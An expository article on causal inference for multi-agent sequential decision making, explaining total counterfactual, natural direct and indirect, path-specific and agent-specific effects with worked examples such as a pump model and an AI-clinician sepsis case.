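# Agent-specific and path-specific counterfactual effects in multi-agent sequential decision making

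## The total counterfactual effect of one agent's action

A counterfactual effect is the difference between what would have happened under some alternative and what did happen. When several agents act over time, one agent's action usually affects the outcome both by changing the environment and by changing what the other agents do later. Agent-specific effects measure the part of the effect that passes through the later actions of chosen agents, while path-specific effects measure the part that passes along chosen arrows of a causal diagram. Both ideas come from causal inference, and researchers have brought them into multi-agent decision making mainly to analyse failures after the fact.

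Agent-specific and path-specific effects both build on a simpler quantity, the total counterfactual effect, which includes an action's influence through every route. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) gives a typical example from a simulator. A clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. That estimate accounts for how the clinician's actions, the AI's actions and the patient's condition would all have changed from step 10 onwards. Computing it requires a model of how the agents and environment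 affect one another, and that model must treat chance in a particular way.

### Several agents in one environment

The usual model is the multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP). *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) describes it as a general framework for agents that plan together. An MMDP has a set of states, agents numbered 1 to n, a set of actions for each agent, a probability distribution over starting states, and a finite number of time steps, the horizon h. At each step t, every agent picks an action, and these choices form the joint action a. The environment then moves from state s to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a).

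In a Markov model, what happens next depends only on the current state and the current joint action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. Triantafyllou and colleagues also include rewards in the state, which lets them treat how well things went as another state variable.

Each agent i has a policy πᵢ, which gives the probability πᵢ(aᵢ | s) that it takes action aᵢ in state s. The agents observe the state and then choose their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states and joint actions in one complete run, from the starting state to the final state. The factual trajectory, usually written τ, is the one that actually occurred.

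In the sepsis case, the AI makes a recommendation, then the clinician looks at both the patient and the recommendation and decides whether to override it. This is a turn-based MMDP, a special case in which one agent acts at a time and the state the second agent sees includes the first agent's action.

### From probabilities to equations

An MMDP's probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened in a particular run. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) explains why with an example. Alice had offers from two companies, joined the first, and now wonders how things would have gone at the second. Success rates at each company describe people in general, but she wants to know how she would have done at the second company as it was that month, including working conditions she could not see when she chose. To answer this, one writes the outcome as a function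 of her choice, what she knew, and an unobserved "scenario", then changes the choice while keeping the scenario fixed.

A structural causal model, or SCM, does this for every variable in a system. Each observed variable X gets one equation,

X = f(direct causes of X, U),

where U is a noise variable, the unobserved random input that belongs to X alone. The function f has no randomness in it. All the chance in the system sits in the noise variables, which have their own probability distribution. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces the causal graph, and the graph must contain no loops. In the work on MMDPs the noise variables are also independent of one another, so that no hidden common cause ties, say, the clinician's whims to the patient's luck.

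For an MMDP with fixed policies the equations take a simple form. Write Sₜ for the state at step t, Aᵢₜ for the action of agent i at that step, and Aₜ for the joint action. Then

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ₊₁)

Aᵢₜ = gᵢ(Sₜ, Wᵢₜ)

where Uₜ₊₁ is the noise variable of the new state and Wᵢₜ that of the agent's action. The starting state depends only on its own noise. In the causal graph, arrows run from each state to all the actions taken in it, and from the state and those actions to the next state. No arrow joins two actions at the same step.

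The equations must reproduce the MMDP's probabilities. For every state s, joint action a and next state s′, the noise values that send (s, a) to s′ must have a combined probability of T(s′ | s, a). The equations must also match the probabilities in each agent's policy and those of the starting state. For example, if a treatment leaves a patient stable with probability 0.7 and critical with probability 0.3, U can be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the next state is "stable" if U is below 0.7 and "critical" otherwise. Buesing and colleagues prove that a construction of this kind always works for a single decision maker, even one who sees the state only partly. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *Agent-Specific Effects* that the result extends directly to several agents.

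Once every noise variable, including those of the agents, has a value, the equations yield a single trajectory. If a clinician overrides the AI in some states only half the time, the noise variable Wᵢₜ represents whatever determined the clinician's choice on that occasion. Holding it constant means considering what the same clinician, in the same frame of mind, would do when faced with a different patient state.

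### Hard and natural interventions

An intervention replaces an equation. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, written do(Aᵢₜ := a), replaces the equation for agent i's action at step t with the constant a. This removes the arrows into that action, because the action no longer depends on the state. All other equations stay the same, including the other agents' policies and agent i's own equations at later steps. Yₐ denotes the value the outcome variable Y would have had under action a. It depends on the noise, so it is a random variable until the noise is known.

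A natural intervention replaces a variable's equation with the value the variable would have taken under some other intervention. For example, one might leave agent 1's action alone and set agent 2's later action to whatever agent 2 would have done had agent 1 acted differently. This value is not a single constant because it depends on the noise. Agent 2 would have braked under one setting of the noise and carried straight on under another. Agent 2 then acts as if agent 1 had acted differently, while the rest of the system still responds to what agent 1 actually did. The total counterfactual effect requires only a hard intervention, but natural interventions are needed to define an effect that passes through some agents and not others.

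### Inferring the noise, changing the action, recomputing

Counterfactual inference in an SCM has three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Work out what the noise variables must have been, or how probable their various values are, in light of what happened.
2. Replace the equation of the variable one wants to change.
3. Run the changed equations forward with the noise from step 1.

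Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, ask what exam score a student, Joe, would have got had he done twice the homework. X is his time in an after-school programme, H is the amount of homework he does, and Y is his exam score, all measured in standard deviations above the average. The equations are H = 0.5X + U_H and Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y. Joe's figures are X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5.

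Joe's noise values follow by subtraction. U_H is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and U_Y is 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75, so he does better in exams than his programme time and homework would predict. Replacing the homework equation with H = 2 gives a score of 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. For a randomly chosen student with Joe's programme time and H set to 2, the best guess would be 1.15, because that student's exam noise averages zero. The difference of 0.75 is Joe's exam noise, U_Y, which the first step recovered.

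The evidence determines the noise exactly in Joe's case, but often it only narrows the range of possible values. In the patient example, suppose a second treatment leaves patients stable when U is below 0.4, which happens with probability 0.4. The patient received the first treatment and is stable, so U is equally likely to be any value below 0.7. Under the second treatment, this patient would have been stable with probability 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, compared with 40% for a new patient. The 57% depends on how the equation maps noise to outcomes, and other equations fit the same probabilities but give different counterfactuals.

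For a whole trajectory, the calculation proceeds one time step at a time. The record contains every state and action, and the noise variables are independent, so each observed transition is evidence only about its own noise variable. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write the result as a new decision process whose transition probabilities at each step give the chance of reaching s′ from state s under action a, given that the real system went from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ under aₜ at that step. If s and a match the real state and action at that step, the next state is the real one with certainty, because the same inputs and the same noise must give the same output.

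The counterfactual run matches the factual one exactly until the changed action, and afterward differs only where the effects of that change have spread. An agent that still faces its factual state takes its factual action, even if its policy is random. Any differences between the two runs therefore come from the altered action, not from new random draws.

### The total counterfactual effect

Let τ be the factual trajectory, let τ(Y) be the value that the outcome had in it, and let a be an alternative to what agent i did at step t. The total counterfactual effect is

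TCFE = E[Yₐ | τ] − τ(Y).

The first term is the expected value of Y had agent i done a, averaged over the noise values that remain possible given τ. The second term is the recorded outcome, τ(Y). Strictly, it is also an expectation, the value of Y with the action set to what it already was, but setting a variable to its actual value changes nothing. Y can be any state variable later than the action. If Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the run failed, the effect is the probability that the run would have succeeded had the agent done a. The 82% in the sepsis case is an effect of this kind.

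A deterministic example, with two agents and one move each, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Agent A sets the pressure S in a pipe to high (S = 1) or low (S = 0). Agent B sees the pressure and starts a pump (B = 1) only when the pressure is high; otherwise the pump stays off (B = 0). The damage is

Y = 2S + 3B + 5SB.

High pressure alone does 2 units of damage, the running pump alone does 3, and the combination adds another 5. In the turn-based MMDP for this example, the pressure is the state in which B acts, and the damage is the final state. A actually chose high pressure and B started the pump, so the damage was 2 + 3 + 5 = 10.

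The counterfactual sets S to 0. The first step does nothing because there is no noise to infer. B's equation still applies, so B sees low pressure and leaves the pump off, and the damage is 0. The total counterfactual effect of choosing low pressure is 0 − 10 = −10. The negative value means that low pressure would have reduced the damage.

This effect is "total" because B is free to respond. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for keeping forensic records of multi-agent AI systems, defines a similar measure, the "systemic effect" of a contribution X. It is the probability of an outcome in the system as it ran, minus its probability with X blanked out while all agents outside X remain free to act again and compensate. *HANSARD* subtracts in the opposite order, so a contribution that raised the probability of harm has a positive value.

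### One run and the average of many

The total counterfactual effect concerns a single run that has been observed. The total causal effect concerns runs that have yet to take place, and is the average outcome if one imposes action a minus the average outcome if one imposes some reference action. Both use the same equations and the same intervention, but they differ in the noise. The total causal effect draws the noise from its original distribution, while the total counterfactual effect uses the distribution updated on the factual trajectory. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, therefore call the causal effect forward-looking and the counterfactual effect retrospective.

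Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use a drive home to illustrate the gap between average outcomes and one person's counterfactual outcome. A driver takes Sepulveda Boulevard instead of the freeway, sits in traffic for an hour, and concludes that the freeway would have been quicker. But the hour-long drive suggests that traffic was unusually heavy, perhaps because of a brush fire, and this may change the estimate for the freeway too. A randomised experiment that assigns drivers to the two roads yields the average time on each, but not how long this driver would have taken on the freeway that evening, because nobody can take both roads at once.

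The pump example shows how much the two can differ when the system involves some chance. Suppose, for this paragraph and the table only, that B's gauge shows the wrong reading in one run out of ten, at random and regardless of the pressure. B still starts the pump when the gauge reads high.

| Gauge in this run | Share of runs | Damage, high pressure | Damage, low pressure | Effect of choosing low |
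|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Wrong | 10% | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Average over fresh runs | | 9.2 | 0.3 | −8.9 |

A planner choosing a standing rule for agent A should use the average in the bottom row, where low pressure reduces damage by 8.9 units. An investigator explaining a particular run can infer from the damage whether the gauge was correct. If the damage was 10, the pump was running at high pressure, so the gauge must have been correct and low pressure would have prevented all the damage. If the damage was 2, the gauge was wrong. With the same gauge fault, low pressure would have led B to start the pump and raised the damage to 3, even though low pressure is better on average.

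The figures for single runs add up to the average: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9. Buesing and colleagues prove more generally that counterfactual distributions, averaged over the runs one would observe, equal the ordinary distribution under the intervention. The result assumes that the model is right. Oberst and Sontag use it in the opposite direction, breaking down the average difference in reward between a proposed treatment policy and the one doctors followed into differences for individual patients. Experts can then review the cases where the two policies would have diverged most.

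Questions of fault usually concern a single run. Oberst and Sontag cite medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury. Evidence that a treatment helps most patients does not show that it would have helped this one.

### Where the number stops

A large total effect shows that the action mattered to the outcome, but not how. *Agent-Specific Effects* has a sepsis example in which the AI suggests treatment C, the patient does badly, and the calculation gives a large total effect for the alternative, treatment E. This effect may arise because the clinician would have responded differently to that suggestion, even if E is no better for the patient than C, so it is not enough to conclude that E was the better medicine. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that the total effect can mislead anyone who uses it to hold the AI to account.

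The pump example has the same ambiguity and is simple enough to check by hand. A chose high pressure, and B ran the pump because the pressure was high. Low pressure would have removed the 2 units that come from pressure alone, the 3 that come from the pump alone, and the 5 that arise only when the two coincide. It is not obvious how to attribute those 5 units, since either lowering the pressure or stopping the pump would have prevented them, so it is unclear how much of the change of −10 runs through B's response.

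## Effects along chosen causal paths

In causal inference, mediation analysis divides a total effect among the causal paths that produce it. The simplest case has a treatment, an outcome, and one mediator, a variable that the treatment affects and that in turn affects the outcome. In the pump example, the pressure is the treatment, agent B's pump is the mediator, and the damage is the outcome. The analysis divides the change of −10 between the direct path and the path through the pump.

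### Direct and indirect effects

Let a* be the reference value of the treatment, a the alternative, M the mediator and Y the outcome. M(a*) is the value the mediator would have under a*, and Y(a, m) is the outcome with the treatment set to a and the mediator set to m. Combining the two gives

Y(a, M(a*)),

the outcome if the treatment were a but the mediator took the value it would have had under a*. This is a nested counterfactual, because the mediator's value comes from one hypothetical world and the treatment's from another. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, give the example of exercise, cholesterol and heart disease. To find out how much exercise prevents disease by means other than cholesterol, one imagines people who exercise but keep the cholesterol levels they would have had without it.

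If the noise is known, the calculation takes two passes through the equations. The first pass sets the treatment to a* and records the mediator. The second uses the same noise, sets the treatment to a, and puts the recorded value in place of the mediator's equation, which is a natural intervention. If the noise is uncertain, one sums over the possible values of the mediator, as Correa and colleagues prove:

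P(Y(a, M(a*)) = y) = Σₘ P(Y(a, m) = y and M(a*) = m).

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used nested counterfactuals to define two effects of moving from a* to a:

- Natural direct effect: NDE(a* → a) = E[Y(a, M(a*))] − E[Y(a*)]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE(a* → a) = E[Y(a*, M(a))] − E[Y(a*)]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had under the changed treatment. In the pump example, a* is high pressure and a is low pressure, and four values of the damage are enough to compute both effects.

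| | B acts as under high pressure (pump on) | B acts as under low pressure (pump off) |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 10 | 2 |
| Low pressure | 3 | 0 |

The natural direct effect is 3 − 10 = −7, and the natural indirect effect is 2 − 10 = −8.

The controlled direct effect instead holds the mediator at a constant m that the analyst picks: E[Y(a, m)] − E[Y(a*, m)]. It is 0 − 2 = −2 with the pump fixed off and 3 − 10 = −7 with the pump fixed on. The second value matches the natural direct effect only because the pump was on anyway. If B's gauge is wrong in one run out of ten, as in the earlier table, the pump stays off at high pressure in those runs. The controlled effect with the pump on is still −7 in every run, but the natural direct effect is −7 when the gauge is correct and −2 when it is wrong, for an average of −6.5. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no variable lies on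 the direct arrow to hold constant.

Which direct effect to use depends on the decision. The controlled effect suits a policy that fixes the mediator, such as giving every patient on a drug the same dose of aspirin. Natural effects suit a policy that removes one causal link and lets everything else vary. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer who wants to remove the side effect needs to know how the drug would perform if patients took only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. That amount differs from patient to patient, so no single fixed dose gives the answer.

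In another of Pearl's examples, the mediator is a second decision maker, a firm's competitor. The natural direct effect is what the firm's decision would achieve if the firm hid it and the competitor carried on as before. The natural indirect effect is what the firm would gain or lose by bluffing, so that the competitor reacts to a decision the firm never took.

### Pearl's identity

The two natural effects in the pump example add up to −15, although the total effect is −10. Pearl proved a different relation that holds in every case. It starts from the fact that setting the treatment to a, and the mediator to the value it would take under a, is the same as setting the treatment alone. The total effect is therefore

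TE = E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a*, M(a*))].

Adding and subtracting E[Y(a*, M(a))] gives

TE = {E[Y(a*, M(a))] − E[Y(a*, M(a*))]} − {E[Y(a*, M(a))] − E[Y(a, M(a))]}.

The first pair of braces contains the natural indirect effect of moving from a* to a. The second contains the natural direct effect of the return journey, which starts under a, leaves the mediator at M(a), and puts the treatment back to a*. So

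TE = NIE(a* → a) − NDE(a → a*).

For the pump, going back from low to high pressure with the pump off raises the damage from 0 to 2, so the total effect is −8 − 2 = −10. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives TE = NDE(a* → a) − NIE(a → a*), which is −7 − 3 = −10 for the pump.

In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up. The 5SB term, for the combination of pressure and pump, makes the pump model non-linear. Starting from high pressure, either change alone removes those 5 units, so both natural effects include them. Starting from low pressure, neither change alone produces them. Pearl's identity measures one effect in each direction, so it counts the 5 units once. The choice of direction determines whether they are assigned to the indirect route, as in the first version of the identity, or the direct route, as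 in the second. Both versions are arithmetically correct, and the run provides no reason to prefer either.

Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, describe a three-way split that reports the interaction separately instead of assigning it to the direct or indirect effect. For a move from low to high pressure, the split is 2 units for the direct route, 3 for the indirect route and 5 for their interaction. They also use "natural indirect effect" for an indirect effect that includes the interaction, paired with a direct effect that excludes it. Pearl defines the term differently, so two papers can report different natural indirect effects from the same model.

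Interactions can make both natural effects zero when the total effect is large. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect of treatment is zero because the untreated patient takes no aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, yet the treatment cures the patient. The identity still holds because withdrawing the treatment while the patient keeps taking aspirin undoes the cure, and subtracting that loss from the zero indirect effect gives the full benefit.

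### Switching off arrows

With more variables, one may want the effect along a single chain, say from the treatment to Z, from Z to W, and from W to the outcome. Holding Z or W constant would block the very chain one wants to measure. Pearl's solution is to act on the arrows instead of the variables, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, built on it. A path-specific effect is computed as follows:

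1. Choose the arrows along which the change may travel, and switch off the rest.
2. In each equation, replace any input that comes through a switched-off arrow with the value it would have had under a*, given the same noise.
3. Set the treatment to a, let everything else respond, and subtract the outcome under a*.

The natural direct effect keeps only the direct arrow from treatment to outcome active, while the natural indirect effect switches off only that arrow. Switching off other sets of arrows can give effects that are neither. Avin and colleagues use the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches, which doctors treat with antibiotics and painkillers. To study how antibiotics interact with AZT, one switches off the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Survival then responds to AZT, pneumonia and painkillers as they are under treatment, but to antibiotics as they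 would have been if the patient had never received AZT. A patient who would have needed antibiotics anyway still benefits from them, which would not happen if the arrow were deleted or antibiotics were withheld.

The one-step sepsis case from Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues works the same way. The AI suggested treatment C, and the alternative was E. With the arrow from the AI's suggestion to the patient's outcome switched off, the clinician reacts to E, but the patient still gets C unless the clinician overrides the suggestion. Any remaining effect must come from the clinician's reaction.

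### Two mediators and four paths

The Job Search Intervention Study, which Steen and Vansteelandt use as an example, randomly assigned 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and 552 to a booklet. The workshops might raise participants' confidence, which might help them find work, and confidence and employment might each reduce symptoms of depression. Confidence comes before re-employment, so confidence is the first mediator (M₁) and re-employment is the second (M₂). The workshops can affect depression along four paths: directly, through confidence alone, through re-employment alone, or through confidence and then re-employment.

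The nested counterfactual now has a separate treatment value for each path:

Y(a₁, M₁(a₂), M₂(a₃, M₁(a₄))).

Here a₁ controls the direct path, a₂ the path through M₁ alone, a₃ the path through M₂ alone, and a₄ the path through both. M₁ appears twice because it affects the outcome both directly and through M₂. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, change these four values one at a time and treat each resulting change in the expected outcome as the effect of that path. The four effects add up to the total effect, but each depends on which paths have already been changed.

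Adding a third agent to the pump example shows how large this dependence can be. Suppose agent C sees the pressure and the pump, and opens a valve only when the pressure is high and the pump is running. The open valve adds 4 units of damage, so the factual damage is 14 and the total effect of low pressure is −14. In the first column of figures, the paths switch to low pressure one after another from top to bottom, and in the second, they switch from bottom to top. In the third, each path switches alone while the other three stay at high pressure.

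| Path from pressure to damage | Top to bottom | Bottom to top | Each alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −7 | −2 | −7 |
| Through the pump only | −3 | −8 | −8 |
| Through the pump, then the valve | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Through the valve only | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Sum | −14 | −14 | −23 |

The valve opens only if C sees both high pressure and a running pump, so whichever path to the valve changes first gets credit for all 4 units. A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that C's direct response to the pressure did not matter.

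The four paths can be switched in 24 orders. Zhou (2020), in *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators*, counts eight definitions of each path's effect, since each of the other three paths can be at either treatment value. With three mediators there are eight paths, and each path's effect has 128 possible definitions. Analysts often merge paths to leave one effect for each mediator and one for the direct path, but *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (2026) points out that this shorter split also depends on the order. Data also cannot determine the many finer effects that require a "recanting witness", such as M₁ here, to take different values on different paths.

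Path-specific effects are nonetheless useful when a single path matters for a clear reason. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for dark-skinned patients. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked whether this error affects how American intensive care units use invasive ventilation. Their mediators were the oxygen measurements and the other clinical measurements that precede them, such as laboratory results. They compared expected ventilation for Black patients with what it would have been if only the oxygen measurements had responded as they would for White patients.

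Across 37,222 admissions in a database covering many hospitals, this path lowered the rate of ventilation for Black patients by 0.21 percentage points and lengthened their ventilation by 2.3 hours. In 4,897 admissions at one Boston hospital, the figures were 0.46 points and 7.4 hours. Leaving out the other clinical measurements could reverse the direction of the estimated disparity. The effect cannot be attributed to faulty readings alone, because the oxygen measurements reflected patients' true oxygen levels as well as the oximeter's errors. The estimates also rely on the assumption that no hidden factor affects both the oxygen measurements and the other clinical measurements.

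### Why a list of paths fails in long runs

In an MMDP, a change in one state can reach the next state directly or through the action of any one of the n agents. That makes n + 1 routes per step and (n + 1)ᵏ paths over k steps. With two agents and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths. The size of each path's effect can depend on the settings of all the others.

Triantafyllou and colleagues observe that many of these paths also correspond to no practical question. In the sepsis simulator, one path might run through the clinician's action at step 11, the AI's action at step 12, and then only the patient's condition. Isolating this path would require the AI at step 12 to respond to the patient's changed condition while the clinician, at the same step, responded to the original one. The result seems unlikely to inform any decision. People reviewing a failed treatment are more likely to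 ask how much of the effect came through all of the clinician's later actions. Agent-specific effects measure this by grouping later actions by who took them.

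## Effects that travel through chosen agents

Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced agent-specific effects for MMDPs. To define one, the analyst picks a set of effect agents, whose responses may carry the effect. All other agents keep the actions they took in the factual trajectory. In the sepsis case, with the clinician as the only effect agent, the agent-specific effect measures how much the AI's recommendation changed the outcome through the clinician's response.

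### Three worlds

Suppose agent i acted at step t, and let a be an alternative action. The definition uses three versions of the run, all with the same noise:

1. In the first world, agent i takes action a, and the environment and all the agents respond.
2. In the second world, agent i takes its factual action. Nothing has changed, so this is simply the factual trajectory.
3. In the third world, agent i again takes its factual action. At every later step, the effect agents do what they did in the first world and the other agents do what they did in the second. The environment responds to this mixture of actions.

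The agent-specific effect is the outcome in the third world minus the outcome in the second. The first world supplies only the effect agents' actions.

For the formal definition, let N be the set of effect agents, and let I be these interventions on the actions after step t:

Aⱼₖ := Aⱼₖ(a) for each agent j in N and each step k > t

Aⱼₖ := τ(Aⱼₖ) for each agent j outside N and each step k > t

Aⱼₖ(a) is the action agent j would have taken at step k if agent i had done a, so the first line consists of natural interventions. The N-specific effect of a is

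ASE_N = E[Y_I | τ] − τ(Y).

The list contains no intervention at step t because the noise inferred from τ already produces the factual action there. If τ leaves the noise uncertain, each possible noise value must be used in both the first and the third world. Agent i can also be an effect agent, and then its own later actions carry part of the effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues also define a forward-looking version, which uses fresh noise and replaces the factual action with a reference action.

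In the pump example with agents A and B, the B-specific effect of low pressure equals the natural indirect effect, −8, because the third world has high pressure and the pump off. Adding agent C, who opens a valve, raises the factual damage to 14. If B is the only effect agent, the pump is off but the valve stays open, so the damage is 6 and the effect is −8. If C is the only effect agent, the pump runs but the valve is closed, so the damage is 10 and the effect is −4. In the list of paths, credit for the valve depended on whether C was responding to the pressure or to the pump. The C-specific effect is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the fact that C would have left the valve closed under low pressure.

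### An AI and a clinician over two steps

In the two-step sepsis case, the AI recommends a treatment (A₀), the clinician accepts or overrides it (H₀), and the patient moves to a new state (S₁). Then the AI recommends again (A₁), the clinician decides again (H₁), and the outcome Y follows. The AI's first recommendation was treatment C, and the alternative is treatment E. With the clinician as the effect agent, the interventions are

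H₀ := H₀(E), A₁ := τ(A₁), H₁ := H₁(E),

and A₀ remains C. The clinician-specific effect is the expected outcome under these interventions, given τ, minus the factual outcome.

H₁(E) is the clinician's second decision in a world where everything has responded to E, including the patient and the AI's second recommendation. Triantafyllou and colleagues chose this definition because the clinician's behaviour depends partly on how the AI behaves, and holding the AI's later recommendations fixed while working out the clinician's response would omit some of that dependence. They then compute the outcome with the recommendations the AI actually made, so that changes in its later recommendations do not contribute to the outcome directly.

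### Two clinicians and two choices of arrows

A path-specific effect would be simpler, but Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that the two natural ways to extend it from one step to two each give the wrong answer for a certain kind of clinician. In the one-step case, the analyst switched off the arrow from the AI's recommendation to the patient's outcome, leaving only the clinician's reaction. Both two-step versions hold the AI's second recommendation at its factual value. They differ in whether they also switch off the arrow from the first recommendation to the patient's next state.

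To put numbers on their argument, suppose that C leaves the patient critical and E leaves the patient stable. At the second step, the AI recommends treatment F in either state, and a clinician who overrides it gives treatment G. The outcome is a recovery score from 0 to 10:

| Patient before the second treatment | Patient gets F | Patient gets G |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (after C) | 4 | 0 |
| Stable (after E) | 10 | 6 |

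The first clinician overrides the AI whenever the patient is critical and otherwise accepts its recommendation, whatever it is. The patient is not critical at the start, so the clinician accepts C. The patient then becomes critical, the clinician overrides F with G, and the score is 0. With E instead of C, the patient would have been stable, the clinician would have accepted F, and the score would have been 10.

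With the treatment arrow off, the changed recommendation reaches only the clinician, who ignores it. The patient still gets C and becomes critical, and the clinician still takes over, so the effect is 0. But E would have changed the clinician's second decision. In the third world, the patient gets C and becomes critical but the clinician accepts F, so the score is 4 and the clinician-specific effect is +4.

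The second clinician accepts whatever the AI recommends. The patient gets C and then F, for a score of 4; the score would have been 10 under E. With the treatment arrow on, the patient gets E and then F, so the path-specific effect is +6. This clinician would have done the same thing in either case, so the whole +6 comes from E being the better treatment. The clinician-specific effect is 0 because the clinician accepts both recommendations in every world, which makes the third world identical to the second.

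| | Total effect of E | Path-specific, treatment arrow off | Path-specific, treatment arrow on | Clinician-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who looks only at the patient | +10 | 0 | +10 | +4 |
| Clinician who always accepts | +6 | 0 | +6 | 0 |

Another choice of arrows gives the right answer for both clinicians. It keeps every arrow on except those from the patient's state and the AI's second recommendation to the final outcome. But it fails for a third clinician, who distrusts C, overrode it with G at the first step, and would have accepted E. The patient's first treatment is then E in the first world and G in the second. In the third world it is C, because the AI recommends C and the clinician accepts it, as they would have accepted E.

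The patient's state at the second step now has three possible values. The clinician's second decision has to respond to the state after E, while the outcome has to depend on the state after C. An arrow that is off carries the factual value, which is the state after G. An arrow that is on carries the value from the modified run. That run has only one value for each variable, so it cannot supply both the state after E to the clinician and the state after C to the outcome. No choice of arrows can therefore reproduce the clinician-specific effect in general.

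### Adding a second set of switched-off arrows

Triantafyllou and colleagues extend path-specific effects so that they can draw on a third world. As before, different arrows out of the same variable can carry different values, a device that *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) calls an edge intervention. A fixed path-specific effect divides the arrows of the causal graph into three groups:

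- Effect arrows carry the value their source would have under the alternative action.
- Reference arrows carry the value their source would have under the reference action.
- The remaining arrows carry whatever value their source takes in the modified run itself.

The analyst sets the treatment to its reference value, runs the modified equations, and subtracts the ordinary outcome under that value. An ordinary path-specific effect has only one group of switched-off arrows, and the analyst computes it with the treatment set to the alternative value.

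An agent-specific effect is the fixed path-specific effect in which all arrows out of the effect agents' later actions are effect arrows and all arrows out of other agents' later actions are reference arrows. The arrows out of states belong to the third group, so the patient's condition develops normally from the mixture of actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this equivalence one time step at a time. If the two models agree on the state at one step, they agree on the next state, because the same actions and noise determine it.

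This also means that a path carries the change exactly when the last action on it belongs to an effect agent. If the last action before the outcome belongs to an effect agent, it has its first-world value, and everything before it on the path has responded to the alternative. If it belongs to any other agent, it has its factual value. In the two-step case, a path that runs through the AI's second recommendation and then the clinician's second decision counts toward the clinician-specific effect, but a path that runs through the clinician's first decision and then directly from the AI's second recommendation to the outcome does not.

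Ordinary path-specific effects are also a special case, once a total effect is added. Let x be the alternative value of the treatment and x* the reference value. The analyst leaves the group of reference arrows empty, uses the arrows switched off in the path-specific effect as the effect arrows, and swaps x and x*. This gives the path-specific outcome minus the outcome under x. Adding the total effect of moving from x* to x gives the path-specific outcome minus the outcome under x*, which is the path-specific effect. For the direct effect of low pressure in the pump example, the fixed effect is 3 − 0 = 3. Adding the total effect of −10 gives −7, which matches the natural direct effect.

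### Actions in states where no agent would take them

The third world can contain behaviour that no agent's policy would produce. The clinician who looks only at the patient takes over every critical patient, but the clinician-specific effect of +4 comes from a world where this clinician leaves one to the AI. Similarly, the clinician who distrusts C accepts it in the third world. Each action has probability zero under that clinician's policy, so noise could never produce it.

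The later paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues has a clear example of this. A language model directs two actors that deliver coloured objects across a grid. An actor loses points for crossing a coloured cell, but far fewer if it carries an object of the same colour. One actor picked up a pink object. Had it picked up a green one, the language model would have sent it to the green delivery point by a different route. To measure the effect that passes through all the agents, the paper has the actor follow the green route but applies the penalties for carrying the pink object. The actor then loses an average of 40 points instead of 10 on each of the route's four green cells. In the two sample runs that the paper prints, the total reward is 183.2 with the pink object and 199.0 with the green one, so the extra penalties are far larger than the gain from switching objects.

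Critics of mediation analysis have long objected to such mixtures. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the nested counterfactual hard to understand, because under treatment the mediator must take its value under treatment, not the value it would have without treatment. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) says that the nested counterfactual matches no experiment on the treatment and the mediator, because one person cannot receive both treatments at once. The agent-specific effect has the same difficulty, because nobody can observe the clinician's response to E and then go back and give the same patient C.

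The mismatch also limits what we can learn from data. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) reviews the usual conditions for estimating natural effects, one of which is that every value of the mediator must be possible under every treatment. The first clinician violates this condition. Their records contain no critical patient left to the AI, so they provide no evidence for the score of 4. That evidence would have to come from other clinicians' patients, or from a simulator that specifies what happens after every action in every state.

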